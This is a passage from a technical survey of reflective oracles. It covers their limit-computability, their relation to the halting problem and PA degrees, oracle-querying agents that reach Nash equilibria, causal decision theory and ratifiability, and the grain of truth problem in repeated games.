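The search never runs out of branches, because for every level k, rounding a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to the nearest multiple of 2⁻ᵏ gives an oracle that passes the check at that level. A cautious run never outputs a bit with more probability than the real run does. So if the cautious run outputs 1 with probability above p, the real run does too, which means the oracle must answer 1 with certainty, and rounding leaves that answer unchanged. Leike and colleagues present their argument as a constructive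 proof that reflective oracles exist, but this step starts from a reflective oracle, and only the fixed-point theorem provides one.

Each level has finitely many partial oracles, so the program can change its choice at level 1 only finitely often, then its choice at level 2 only finitely often, and so on. In the limit it settles on one infinite branch. The entries along that branch converge, because after level k an entry can move by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ + 2⁻ᵏ⁻² + …, which is 2⁻ᵏ. The limit is reflective. If some machine outputs 1 with probability above p under the limiting oracle, then a long enough cautious run also does, and the check forces the entry to be 1 from that level on.

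Suppose, for example, that by level 10 the liar's query with p = ½ is on the list and the liar finishes within ten steps. If the entry is v, the cautious run outputs 0 with probability v − 1/1024 and 1 with probability 1 − v − 1/1024. The check fails if either probability is above ½, so only 511/1024, 512/1024 and 513/1024 pass out of 1,025 possible values. Each further level halves the range, so the entry converges to ½.

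For other queries, the search can keep a wrong entry for a long time. Suppose M runs for a billion steps and then outputs 1. Before level one billion, no cautious run can reach that output, so an entry of 0 for (M, ½) passes every check. Then the check requires a 1. The search allows only small adjustments, which cannot move the entry from 0 to 1, so it has to back up to the level where it first chose the entry. Other machines run for much longer, and no program can calculate in advance how long the search must run before its guesses are close. The search is also infeasible in practice, because there are about 10³⁰ partial oracles at level 10 alone.

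The margin of 2⁻ᵏ comes from Wyeth and colleagues' version. The 2016 paper used half that margin, which is slightly too small for its proof. The proof works only if the probability of each answer in the cautious run never falls from one level to the next. With the smaller margin, if an entry drops from ½ at level 1 to ¼ at level 2, the probability of the answer 1 falls from ¼ to ⅛.

Wyeth and colleagues also extend the search to larger alphabets, where each query has a separate entry for every output symbol. They add conditions to the check so that the crossover points sum to 1 in the limit:

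- for a given machine and symbol, the entries must not increase as p increases, and at most one of them may be different from 0 and 1;
- if we take for each symbol the largest p with entry 1, these numbers must add up to at most 1;
- if we take for each symbol the smallest p with entry 0, these numbers must add up to at least 1.

For example, with three symbols, a partial oracle with entry 1 at p = 0.4 for every symbol fails the check, because the sum is 1.2. As the list of queries grows, for each symbol, the largest p with entry 1 and the smallest p with entry 0 converge to a single point. The check then forces these points to sum to exactly 1 across the symbols. When there are two symbols, the same search produces a step reflective oracle, which the 2016 search did not guarantee.

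### Why no reflective oracle is computable

An ordinary program can at best approximate a reflective oracle with guesses that converge at an unknown speed. Suppose a program could estimate every answer probability of some reflective oracle O to any desired accuracy. Then we could build a machine T that uses this program, without querying O, to estimate the probability that O answers 1 to (T, ½) to within ⅓. T outputs 0 if the estimate is above ½ and 1 otherwise.

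T always halts and uses no randomness, so it outputs the same bit every time. If that bit is 1, O must answer 1 with certainty, so the estimate is at least ⅔ and T outputs 0. If that bit is 0, O must answer 0 with certainty, so the estimate is at most ⅓ and T outputs 1. Both cases contradict the assumed output, so the program cannot exist.

The ordinary liar avoids this contradiction because it gets only a random answer, not the probability that the oracle answers 1. This remains true if the query is repeated. A machine that made the same query about itself 999 times and output the opposite of the majority answer would still be consistent with an oracle that answers 1 half the time. T leads to the contradiction because it calculates the probability as a number, which removes all the randomness. It cannot use the tree search for this calculation, because there is no way to compute when the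 current guess is within ⅓ of the limit.

The post *Resource limited reflective oracles* describes explicitly computable oracles that give accurate answers about machines that have access to the same oracle and finish within a time limit. A machine like T is not a counterexample, because it cannot calculate the oracle's answers within that limit.

### Reflective oracles and the halting problem

Leike and colleagues use the limit-computable oracle to prove the previous section's claim that no single machine can decide halting with every reflective oracle.

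Suppose there were a machine H that decided halting with any reflective oracle. H would output 1 with probability above ½ for a program that halts, and 0 with probability above ½ for one that runs forever. Let O be the limit-computable oracle. The proof has three steps.

1. The oracle's answer to the query about H, with some program as input and p = ½, is certain and correct. So a machine with access to O can decide halting without any randomness.
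2. Such a machine can also estimate O's answer probabilities. The tree search gives a sequence of guesses for each of them. For the kth guess, write an ordinary program that looks for a later guess more than ¼ away and halts if it finds one. If this program never halts, the kth guess is within ¼ of the limit. The machine tries k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds a k for which the program never halts, and it must find one because the guesses converge.
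3. Now build a machine that estimates O's answer about itself in this way and outputs the opposite. It always halts and has no randomness, so it leads to the same contradiction as T.

The published statement of this result is a little too broad. It requires only that H output 1 with probability below ½ when the program runs forever. A machine that runs the program and outputs 1 if the program halts already satisfies that, because it outputs nothing when the program runs forever. The proof requires H to output 0 with probability above ½ in that case, as above.

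The argument applies to every limit-computable reflective oracle, so no machine can decide halting with any of them. Some other reflective oracles do allow a machine to decide it. To construct one, let Z be a machine that loops forever on every input. The definition allows any answers to queries about Z that have a crossover point, so we can use them to encode whether programs halt. We set the crossover point to 1 when the input is the text of a program that halts, and to 0 when the program runs forever. Since we may fix some answers in advance, there is a reflective oracle with these answers about Z. A machine with this oracle can find out whether any ordinary program halts by making one query about Z at p = ½.

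A different oracle's answers about Z may be arbitrary, which makes the same query useless, so no single machine works with all of them. The oracle with the halting problem written into it cannot be limit-computable, since no limit-computable reflective oracle lets a machine decide halting. Wyeth and colleagues generalize this by showing that every probability measure on sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, because the oracle is free to complete Z to that measure. Some measures are not limit-computable, so some reflective oracles are not either.

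### How strong a reflective oracle has to be

Computability theorists compare oracles by their Turing degrees. Two oracles have the same degree if a program with access to either one can compute the other. A reflective oracle can have an arbitrarily high degree, because its answers about Z can encode any infinite sequence of bits.

In the consistent guessing problem, which Scott Aaronson named, the task is to guess a bit for a program that may output 1, output 0 or run forever. The guess must match the program's output if it halts, and can be either bit if it doesn't. A halting oracle makes this easy. The post *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* proves that no single machine can decide halting correctly with every oracle that solves the guessing problem.

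Any reflective oracle solves it too. A machine can guess M's output by querying (M, ½) and keeping the first answer, since the oracle may randomize and a second call could return a different one. If M outputs a bit, the oracle's answer is that bit.

Logicians say that the oracles that solve this problem have PA degree. The name comes from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, because these are the oracles that can compute a complete and consistent extension of it. The survey *Probabilistic Inductive Inference* describes them as the oracles that can extend any partly defined computable function with values 0 and 1 to a fully defined one. *Bad oracles in higher computability and randomness* (2019) notes that an oracle can compute a point in every non-empty effectively closed set exactly when it has PA degree. A set is effectively closed if a program can eventually rule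 out each non-member.

The tree search has this form. A program can rule out a bad branch by finding the level at which every continuation fails the check, but it can never confirm a good one. An oracle for consistent guessing removes the need to back up. Suppose the search must choose between two nodes, A and B, at least one of which has an infinite branch below it. A program can explore below both nodes until it finds that everything below one of them fails, then output 1 if that node is B or 0 if it is A. The search goes to A if the oracle's guess about this program is 1, and to B if it is 0. If only one node has an infinite branch below it, the program halts and the guess is correct. If both do, the program runs forever and either choice is fine. With more than two nodes, the search compares them in pairs.

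Every reflective oracle therefore gives consistent guesses, and every source of consistent guesses gives some reflective oracle. In this sense the two problems are equally hard. A commenter on the post about consistent guessing calls them "pretty similar" and adds, without proof, that reflective oracles have low solutions. An oracle is low if deciding halting for machines that use it is no harder than deciding halting for ordinary programs. By the standard low basis theorem, every infinite computable binary tree has a low branch. The theorem applies to the tree of partial oracles once each choice among several continuations is rewritten as a series of choices between two, so a low reflective oracle exists. Every low oracle is limit-computable, so this result is slightly stronger than that of Leike and colleagues, whose search does not necessarily find a low oracle. Wyeth and colleagues name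 the computability properties of reflective oracles as a subject for further research.

### What becomes computable with the oracle

The later results about games depend on the oracle less directly, through the class of all probability measures that machines can sample with its help. If the oracle is limit-computable, so is every completed probability of every machine, because a program can run the binary search on its current guesses about the oracle.

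Choosing another oracle changes the class, but some measures belong to it whichever oracle is chosen. Wyeth and colleagues prove this for any measure ν whose probabilities ν(x) an ordinary program can estimate. A machine estimates ν(xa)/ν(x), the probability that the symbol a follows the string x, and draws the next symbol accordingly. If ν(x) is 0, the machine may never halt and different oracles may complete its output differently, but this affects only strings that already have probability 0. The same machine therefore samples ν with every reflective oracle.

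They leave open whether any other measures are computable with every reflective oracle. The tree search suggests there are none. By another standard theorem about trees of this kind, a sequence of bits that is computable from every infinite branch is also computable without any branch. This theorem probably extends from bits to probabilities, and if so, any measure computable with every reflective oracle must be estimable.

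With any one reflective oracle, the class contains the version of Solomonoff's prior described in the previous section, so this predictor's forecasts are computable with the same oracle that defines the class. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, calls such a predictor optimal because its probabilities never fall below a fixed fraction of any given member's. Kusum contrasts this with a deterministic oracle, which cannot compute the optimal predictor for the class it defines, just as ordinary programs cannot compute Solomonoff's prior. A stronger oracle that decides halting for machines with the first oracle can compute that predictor, but it also enlarges the class of hypotheses, and the larger class needs another predictor that the stronger oracle cannot compute.

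Any hypothesis that a program can compute from those forecasts also belongs to the class. Kusum asks whether, conversely, one predictor's forecasts can be enough to compute every hypothesis in the class. Optimality alone does not ensure this, because for any measure that gives every string positive probability, there is another measure that agrees with it to within a factor of two on every string but cannot be computed from it.

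Kusum therefore builds a special predictor from an ordinary optimal one. It uses the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on for storage, and no sequence can begin with more than one of them. Each string corresponds to one hypothesis and one history, and stores the probability r that the hypothesis assigns to a 1 after that history. The new predictor stores r by giving a 1 the probability ⅓ + r/3 after the string, and elsewhere it predicts as the old one did. Anyone with the forecasts can recover r by tripling the forecast probability of a 1 after the string and subtracting 1.

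The change affects at most one prediction along any sequence, and the altered probability is always between ⅓ and ⅔. The new predictor therefore gives every string at least a third of the probability that the old one gave it, so it is still optimal. The hypotheses computable from its forecasts are exactly the members of the class. Kusum leaves open whether the ordinary optimal predictor already has this property.

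## How agents that use the oracle come to play a Nash equilibrium

With a single query to a reflective oracle, a program can act optimally in a world that contains other such programs. Fallenstein and colleagues base this agent on causal decision theory, so it evaluates each action by what that action would cause. When several of these agents share a world, their choice probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, although their programs contain no reference to games or equilibria.

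### An agent that makes one query

The agent models the world as a program W that simulates the whole environment, including the agent, and returns a description of what happened. If the agent is unsure which environment it is in, W first picks one at random according to the agent's probabilities. W can query the oracle, so the environment can contain other machines that also query it.

In Fallenstein and colleagues' simplest example, the agent gets $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. W runs the agent's program, A, and returns the payoff for its action. To compare the two actions, the agent needs a counterfactual version, W(a), that takes the action as an input instead of running A, so W(0) returns $20 and W(1) returns $15. If A controls a robot, W(a) simulates the robot's surroundings with the output of the robot's decision-making component replaced by a. W(a) must agree with W when a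 is the action A actually takes.

The agent also has a utility function, a table that gives every possible outcome a rational number between 0 and 1. It wants the action with the higher expected utility. It could try running W(0) and W(1) many times and averaging the results, but if another agent in the environment did the same, neither would ever finish. Instead, the agent makes a query about a machine E, which does the following:

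- it runs W(1) and looks up the utility of the outcome, u(1);
- it runs W(0) and looks up the utility of the outcome, u(0);
- it outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, and otherwise outputs 0.

The outcomes may vary from run to run, so E's overall probability of outputting 1 depends on the expected utilities of the two actions, U(1) and U(0). This probability is ½ + ½(U(1) − U(0)), which is above ½ when action 1 is better and below ½ when action 0 is better. The agent can therefore make the query (E, ½) and take the answer as its action, so its entire program can be A = O(E, ½).

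Suppose $20 has utility 0.8 and $15 has utility 0.6. Then E outputs 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent gets $20. The agent would choose just as reliably if the utilities differed by a billionth. If they were equal, the oracle could give either answer, but both actions would be equally good. The agent never has to find out whether there is a tie, whereas AIXI does, and this keeps AIXI from being limit-computable.

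A makes one call to the oracle and halts without ever running E, so any other program can safely run A. W(a) can therefore simulate an environment containing many such agents and still halt. The agents' programs refer to one another's text, which Kleene's theorem allows.

With more than two actions, the agent compares action 0 with action 1, then compares the winner with action 2, and so on. It has to remember each winner, because repeating a query about a tie might give a different answer. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, all three actions are equally good against an opponent who plays each a third of the time. The agent also plays each a third of the time if the oracle picks rock or paper with equal probability and then picks scissors over the winner with probability ⅓.

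### Several agents in one world

Now suppose n agents share a world, and each has two actions. A program F takes their actions and returns the outcome. Agent i's counterfactual program, Wᵢ(a), runs the other agents' programs to get their actions, then passes those actions to F with a as agent i's action. Each agent has its own utility function and its own machine Eᵢ, and its program is Aᵢ = O(Eᵢ, ½). Agent i takes action 1 with probability sᵢ. Calls to the oracle are independent, so the agents randomize independently, as players do in a Nash equilibrium.

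Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on the n queries (Eᵢ, ½). Let Uᵢ(a) be agent i's expected utility from action a, given how the other agents behave. There are three cases.

| Expected utilities | Condition for a Nash equilibrium | Condition for a reflective oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Uᵢ(1) > Uᵢ(0) | Agent i always takes action 1 | P(Eᵢ = 1) > ½, so the answer is always 1 |
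| Uᵢ(1) < Uᵢ(0) | Agent i always takes action 0 | P(Eᵢ = 1) < ½, so the answer is always 0 |
| Uᵢ(1) = Uᵢ(0) | Agent i may mix in any way | P(Eᵢ = 1) = ½, so any answer is allowed |

The agent's action is the oracle's answer, so the two conditions are the same in every row.

Any game with two actions per player and rational payoffs can be put in this form, with F outputting the actions. A reflective oracle answers all queries correctly, including these, so the agents play an equilibrium. The proof that reflective oracles exist therefore also proves that every such game has an equilibrium, which is Nash's theorem for these games.

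Every equilibrium of the game also comes from some reflective oracle. Given an equilibrium, we can fix the oracle's answers to the n queries at the equilibrium probabilities. By the stronger existence result in the previous section, some oracle gives these answers and is correct on all other queries. It is also correct on the n fixed queries, because the machines Eᵢ make no other queries and the probabilities form an equilibrium. If a game has several equilibria, the one the agents play therefore depends on the oracle.

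A game's equilibria correspond one-to-one with reflective oracles' possible answers to the n queries. In the 2015 digest, jessicata describes the correspondence as one between equilibria and the oracles themselves, but two oracles can give the same answers about a game and different answers about the truth-teller. Wyeth and colleagues later extend the construction of equilibria from games with a single simultaneous choice to games with many moves.

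### An uneven game of Matching Pennies

Suppose the matcher gets 1 if both play heads and ½ if both play tails. The mismatcher gets 1 for any mismatch, and all other payoffs are 0. Let action 1 be heads, and let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that the matcher and the mismatcher play heads.

The matcher's expected payoff is s₂ from heads and ½(1 − s₂) from tails. The mismatcher's is 1 − s₁ from heads and s₁ from tails. Putting these into the formula for E gives:

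- P(E₁ = 1) = ¼ + ¾s₂ for the matcher's machine;
- P(E₂ = 1) = 1 − s₁ for the mismatcher's machine.

If s₂ is above ⅓, then P(E₁ = 1) is above ½, so the oracle's answer always leads the matcher to play heads. But then P(E₂ = 1) is 0, so the mismatcher never plays heads, which contradicts s₂ being above ⅓. If s₂ is below ⅓, the matcher always plays tails, so the mismatcher always plays heads, which contradicts s₂ being below ⅓. So s₂ must be ⅓. Since the mismatcher is then randomizing, P(E₂ = 1) must be exactly ½, and s₁ is ½.

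The oracle must therefore answer 1 half the time to the matcher's query and a third of the time to the mismatcher's. With even payoffs, both probabilities would be ½. When heads is more valuable to the matcher, the matcher still plays heads half the time, but the mismatcher plays it less often, because the mismatcher's probability has to make the matcher indifferent. E₂ looks up only the mismatcher's utilities, but it also depends on the matcher's, because it runs the matcher's program, which queries the oracle about E₁, and E₁ uses the matcher's utilities.

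### Building an oracle from a game

Fallenstein and colleagues also build a game from a set of queries. Any Nash equilibrium of the game gives an oracle that is reflective on those queries. The set must be finite, and the machines in it must never make a query outside it. Each machine must also make at most a fixed number B of calls, whatever the oracle answers. This bound excludes the looping machine L, which can repeat its query any number of times.

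For each query (M, p), the game has a main player who chooses 1 or 0. The oracle will answer 1 with the same probability that this player chooses 1. Choosing 0 always gives a payoff of p, and choosing 1 should give an expected payoff of P(M = 1). The main player then has to choose 1 if P(M = 1) is above p and 0 if it is below, as reflectivity requires.

To arrange this average, the game must supply the answers that M receives from the oracle. If M makes a query about itself, we cannot use the main player's own choice as the answer, because the answer would always be 1 when we work out the payoff from choosing 1. M may also repeat a query and get independent answers. So each main player has B copy players, who must choose 1 with the same probability as the main player but independently of it.

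Each copy player also has an auxiliary player, whose purpose is to make the copy player's probability equal the main player's. The payoffs are:

- the copy player gets 1 if it matches the auxiliary player, and otherwise 0;
- the auxiliary player gets 1 if it matches the main player and the copy player does not, and otherwise 0.

Let q be the probability that the main player chooses 1, and r the probability that the copy player does. The auxiliary player's expected payoff is r(1 − q) from choosing 0 and q(1 − r) from choosing 1, a difference of r − q. If r were greater than q, the auxiliary player would always choose 0, and the copy player would match it, making r equal to 0. If r were less than q, both would always choose 1, making r equal to 1. Both cases are impossible because q is between 0 and 1, so r = q.

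A game for n queries has n(2B + 1) players: n main players, nB copy players and nB auxiliary players. For the liar M = 1 − O(M, p), both n and B are 1, so there are three players. Take p = 0.3. The main player gets 0.3 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it gets 1 if the copy player chooses 0 and nothing if the copy player chooses 1. If the main player chooses 1 with probability x, so does the copy player, so the main player gets 1 − x on average for choosing 1. If x were below 0.7, the main player would always choose 1, making x equal 1. If x were above 0.7, it would always choose 0, making x equal 0. Both are contradictions, so x is 0.7 and the main player is indifferent. This is the same answer probability we found directly from the definition. The auxiliary player flips a fair coin, which leaves the copy player indifferent as well.

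The variant N, which makes its query twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0, needs five players. It outputs 1 with probability (1 − x)², or 1 − 2x + x², and the two copy players supply the two independent answers needed for the x² term. At equilibrium x is 1 − 1/√2, even though every payoff is rational. When payoffs are rational, a two-player game always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, but in some games with three or more players, every equilibrium involves irrational probabilities.

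For these finite sets, Nash's theorem therefore replaces the infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorem. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria also finds the oracle's answers, though it can only approximate irrational answers with decimals.

### Why the agents hold one another's behavior fixed

The proof that the agents play an equilibrium depends on Wᵢ(a) changing agent i's action while leaving the other agents' programs unchanged. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, gives a game in which this matters. The first number in each cell is your payoff, and the second is the other player's.

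| | Other player chooses B₁ | Other player chooses B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A₁ | 3, 10 | 0, 1 |
| You choose A₂ | 10, 1 | 2, 10 |

Suppose a player is sure that the other player has predicted its choice and will make the best reply to it. An evidential decision theorist treats its action as evidence about the other player's, so it compares a payoff of 3 for A₁ with 2 for A₂ and chooses A₁. A causal decision theorist chooses A₂, because its action cannot influence the other player's and A₂ has the higher payoff against either choice. The agent with the oracle also chooses A₂, because its counterfactual program assigns the same probabilities to the other player's choices whichever action it considers. The other player then chooses B₂, which gives the game's only equilibrium.

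Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, illustrates the mistake with arithmetic. Suppose you have won prizes of $58 and $67, and can collect them only if you mark the correct total on a multiple-choice test. If you are good at arithmetic, you can be confident that if you are going to mark $130, $130 is correct. But it would be foolish to mark $130 because it is more than $125, since your answer doesn't change the sum. Similarly, in a game of chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve, you may think that if you are going to drive straight, the other driver expects it. If both drivers treat this as a reason to drive straight, they crash.

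Requiring W(a) to agree with W on the action actually taken doesn't rule this reasoning out. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and an exact copy of it, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent defects if its counterfactual program changes only its own action, and cooperates if the program changes the copy's action too. If the agent never randomizes, both programs agree with W on the action it actually takes. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, so the theorem depends on using the causal program, which changes only the agent's own action.

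The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defends defection on the grounds that cooperating is a sign that your twin cooperates but doesn't cause it to. Others think an agent should choose as if it were deciding what its program does wherever it runs, which is roughly the idea of updateless decision theory. jessicata tried to define such an agent with reflective oracles, but found the result unsatisfactory because the agent acted as if its decision determined only the actions of exact copies.

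### Choices that remain best once made

Causal decision theory has difficulty with predictors. Gibbard and Harper illustrated this with a story about a man who has an appointment with Death. At midnight he can be in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who is good at predicting him, will look for him in one of the two cities. Whichever city the man decides on, his decision is evidence that Death will be there, so the other city looks better.

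Philosophers call an option ratifiable, or self-ratifying, if it still looks best once the agent takes into account that it is choosing that option. Harper defines this within causal decision theory. Let U_A(X) be the expected utility of option X, calculated with the beliefs the agent would have on learning that it had chosen A. Then A is ratifiable if U_A(A) is at least as large as U_A(X) for every option X. Neither city is ratifiable, but flipping a fair coin is if Death can predict that the man will flip it but not how it will land.

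Fallenstein and colleagues say that reflectivity constrains the players' mixed strategies much as self-ratification does in James Joyce and Allan Gibbard's account. An agent evaluates its options in a world whose other inhabitants may already have predicted how likely the agent is to take each one. Unlike self-ratification, which tests one agent's option, reflectivity has to hold for every agent's query at once.

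Harper gives dying a utility of −100 and surviving 0, and adds 5 for staying in Damascus, where the man could visit his mother. We can put Death into the world program in two ways. In the first, Death is another agent that uses the oracle and wants to find the man. The man stays in Damascus with probability ½, as in Harper's solution, and Death goes there with probability 0.525. As in the uneven game, the bonus changes only the opponent's probability.

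In the second version, Death runs the man's program once and goes to whichever city it outputs, with no goals or choice of its own. If the man stays in Damascus with probability s, then Damascus has expected utility 5 − 100s and Aleppo has −100(1 − s), which are equal when s is 0.525. If s were higher, the oracle would always send the man to Aleppo, and if s were lower, the oracle would always keep him in Damascus, so s must be 0.525. Harper also describes a man who repeatedly revises his inclination to stay and updates his forecast of Death to match, and reports that he again gets stuck at ½. On those assumptions, though, he would also get stuck at 0.525.

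The second version has only one player, but the payoff of each action depends on the oracle's answers. Fallenstein and colleagues' theorem covers this case because it defines the payoffs for a given oracle. The predictor affects the man's choice in much the same way whether or not it is a rational agent. Gibbard reaches the same conclusion using an imaginary gene that makes smoking dangerous and also makes people reckless enough to smoke. Choosing to smoke is evidence that you have the gene, so deciding how likely you should be to smoke can be difficult in the same way as a game against another person. He concludes that the difficult cases are those where an action is evidence about something it cannot affect.

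He also finds it strange that game theory requires players to mix equally good actions in particular proportions. He suggests that perhaps neither player has to randomize, as long as each has the right probabilities for what the other will do.

The agent with the oracle makes its query and follows the answer rather than selecting a mixture. In the uneven game, no program for the mismatcher can always take a best action and play tails when there is a tie. Such a program would always make the same choice, so the matcher would match it, and then the opposite choice would be strictly better for the mismatcher. The probability ⅓ arises because the oracle must be right about both players' machines.

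Causal decision theorists disagree about what an agent should do when no option is ratifiable, or when several are. Harper accepts that the theory recommends nothing in the first case. An agent with a reflective oracle always has an action to take, because such an oracle always exists. Even if there were a penalty for being unpredictable, the agent would still randomize, since the penalty would be the same for both actions and would not change how they compare. When several options are ratifiable, the oracle's answers determine which one the agent takes.

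### Whether players need a special status

Fallenstein and colleagues claim to have given classical game theory a foundation that doesn't treat players as special. An agent's program does not distinguish players from other things. An opponent, a predictor that runs the agent's code and a falling rock would all be parts of the same world program. The proof lists the agents to state what they do, but no agent needs that list to choose its action.

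Each agent must still treat its own action differently from everything else. To write W(a), someone has to specify where in the world the agent's output takes effect. This is easy for a robot with a known output signal, but a complete physical description of the world wouldn't mark that place or identify the players. Fallenstein and colleagues take this counterfactual program as given.

Their explanation of mixed strategies is also limited because the theorem is an equivalence. For any one game, assuming that the oracle is reflective on the agents' queries is the same as assuming that the agents play an equilibrium. Reflectivity has the advantage of being a general condition on machines and their output probabilities. It is stated without players or utilities, and it gives an equilibrium in every game at once. But it doesn't explain how a physical process could arrive at a probability of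 ⅓. The oracle supplies that probability in a single step, and in this model the oracle has to be part of the laws of physics. Fallenstein and colleagues suggest imagining a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by fixed rules) whose rules refer to the oracle.

The paper presents the model as an idealization. Real agents have limited computing power and are part of the world they reason about. Studying agents with only the second feature might show which aspects of real systems come from each feature.

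The theorem also assumes that the agents' counterfactual programs all come from the same F, so each agent has a correct model of the world and of the other agents' programs. If the agents have different beliefs, the oracle still gives each one a best action according to its own model, but these actions need not form an equilibrium of the actual game. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a single reflective oracle for learners that start with different priors.

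## The grain of truth problem in repeated games

The agents in the previous section began with a correct model of one another's programs. Players without such a model have to guess how their opponents behave and improve the guess as they play, and it isn't obvious that they will reach an equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that they will if each player's initial beliefs are compatible with what the others do. The theorem assumes such beliefs. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies for which players can have them.

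### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

In a repeated game, the same players face the same simultaneous choice in every round, forever. Later payoffs count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one round later and 0.81 if it comes two rounds later, so a payoff of 1 in every round is worth 10 in total. The theorem has five conditions:

- After each round, every player sees what all the others did.
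- Each player knows its own payoffs, but it need not know anyone else's.
- Each player has beliefs about its opponents' strategies, and believes that they act independently of one another.
- Each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs over the whole game. It may accept a loss now to learn something useful later.
- The actual course of play is absolutely continuous with respect to each player's beliefs. Roughly, no player has ruled out anything that may really happen.

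Under these conditions, for any ε above zero, the players will almost surely, from some time on, behave almost exactly as they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. They don't need to agree on an equilibrium beforehand, have the same beliefs or think their opponents are rational.

Kalai and Lehrer also draw a corollary for players who are unsure of one another's payoffs. Suppose chance picks each player's payoffs from a finite list with known probabilities, and the players are in a Harsanyi-Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is a best response given its own payoffs and what the others would do with each of their possible payoffs. Absolute continuity then holds automatically, because the actual combination of payoffs had a positive probability from the start, and the players eventually behave as if they had known all the payoffs. But *Impossibility of predicting*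 (2012) describes very simple games of incomplete information in which players almost never learn to predict one another even approximately, so absolute continuity must fail in those games.

### Absolute continuity and merging

A player's beliefs, together with its own strategy, give a probability to every event in the game, including events that involve infinitely many rounds, such as "my opponent never defects". The players' real strategies also give each event a probability. Absolute continuity means that any event with probability zero under the player's beliefs also has probability zero under the real strategies, though the player may still give positive probability to events whose real probability is zero.

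The simplest way to satisfy absolute continuity is to give the opponent's real strategy some positive weight w, called the grain of truth. Any event with a real probability of p then has a probability of at least wp under the player's beliefs. Absolute continuity can also hold without a grain of truth. Suppose a player is sure that its opponent plays grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. The opponent actually plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. If both players always cooperate, the two strategies produce the same play, so the player's beliefs satisfy absolute continuity even though they give tit-for-tat no weight.

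A player can give every finite history a positive probability and still fail to learn to predict its opponent. This happens if the player believes that its opponent flips a fair coin in every round, but the opponent always defects. After a thousand defections, the player will still expect cooperation with probability ½. It gives endless defection a probability of zero, although that outcome is certain.

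David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that absolute continuity is enough for learning. Smorodinsky writes in *Compatible Measures and Merging* that predictions of future events under the beliefs and under the truth almost surely become close as information arrives. This convergence, called merging, covers predictions about the whole future as well as the next round.

When a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, its forecasting errors die out. To see why, let R be the real probability of the history so far divided by its probability under the player's beliefs. If those beliefs give the real strategy a weight of 1/1000, R can never exceed 1,000. After each round, R is multiplied by the real probability of the opponent's action and divided by the probability the player had forecast for it. On average, the natural logarithm of R never falls, and when there are two actions and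 the forecast is off by d, it rises by at least 2d². Each round in which the forecast is off by 0.1 or more therefore adds at least 0.02 on average. Since the logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, there can be only about 345 such rounds on average.

Without a positive weight on the real strategy, R need not stay below any fixed number. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* proves that, under absolute continuity, R still settles at a finite positive value, and the forecasts of the whole future then approach the real probabilities.

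QuantEcon also simulates two observers of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One starts by giving heads a probability of about 0.11, and the other about 0.89. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by only about 0.01, but their probabilities for some event about the infinite future still differ by 0.23. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't cover this coin because each observer spreads its prior smoothly over all possible biases, and so gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 65%. A different theorem shows that the observers' forecasts merge anyway. Absolute continuity is therefore sufficient for accurate predictions but not necessary.

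### What "playing like an equilibrium" guarantees

The theorem implies that the players' behavior comes to resemble an equilibrium, but their strategies need not form one. A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs shows the difference. Your payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

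Suppose your opponent is sure that you will always defect. It plays a strategy that defects until you cooperate once and then cooperates forever. That is a best response to its belief, because it never expects to start cooperating. You assign probability 0.02 to this strategy and 0.98 to your opponent always defecting.

With a discount factor of 0.9, defecting forever gives you a total of 10. Cooperating once to test your opponent lowers your first-round payoff by 1. If the test works, you can defect against a cooperator forever, for a total of 36. If it fails, you get 9. The test is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 1/27 (about 0.037), so you never try it.

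All five conditions hold, and both players defect forever. Your strategy is not a best response to your opponent's actual strategy, since you could have had 36 instead of 10. But the two of you behave exactly like players who always defect, and those strategies form a Nash equilibrium. You have learned to predict everything that happens, but not what would have happened if you had cooperated.

In *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games*, Kalai and Lehrer call this situation a subjective equilibrium. Each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly describe the resulting play. Observations can then only confirm the beliefs, even if the beliefs are wrong about situations that never arise. When all actions are visible, play in a subjective equilibrium approximates play in a Nash equilibrium.

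To find the matching Nash equilibrium, we leave the strategies unchanged as long as nobody deviates. If player i deviates, we change the others' strategies so that they respond as i had expected, which leaves i no reason to deviate. This requires everyone to see who deviated. It also requires each player to believe that its opponents' strategies are independent. Otherwise, player 1 might be deterred by the belief that players 2 and 3 would use a hidden coin to coordinate their punishments, even if no pair of independent strategies would deter it.

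### A small class that works

Whether a player's beliefs are compatible with the truth depends on what the opponents do, and the opponents are also choosing best responses to their own beliefs. A consistent theory needs a set of strategies that the players consider possible and that includes their best responses.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose each player thinks the other either plays grim trigger, with probability w, or always defects. A player who cooperates in the first round finds out which it is. Against grim trigger, it can go on cooperating for a total of 30. Against a constant defector, it gets 0 in the first round and then defects, for a total of 9. A player who always defects gets 13 against grim trigger and 10 against a constant defector. So it should cooperate when

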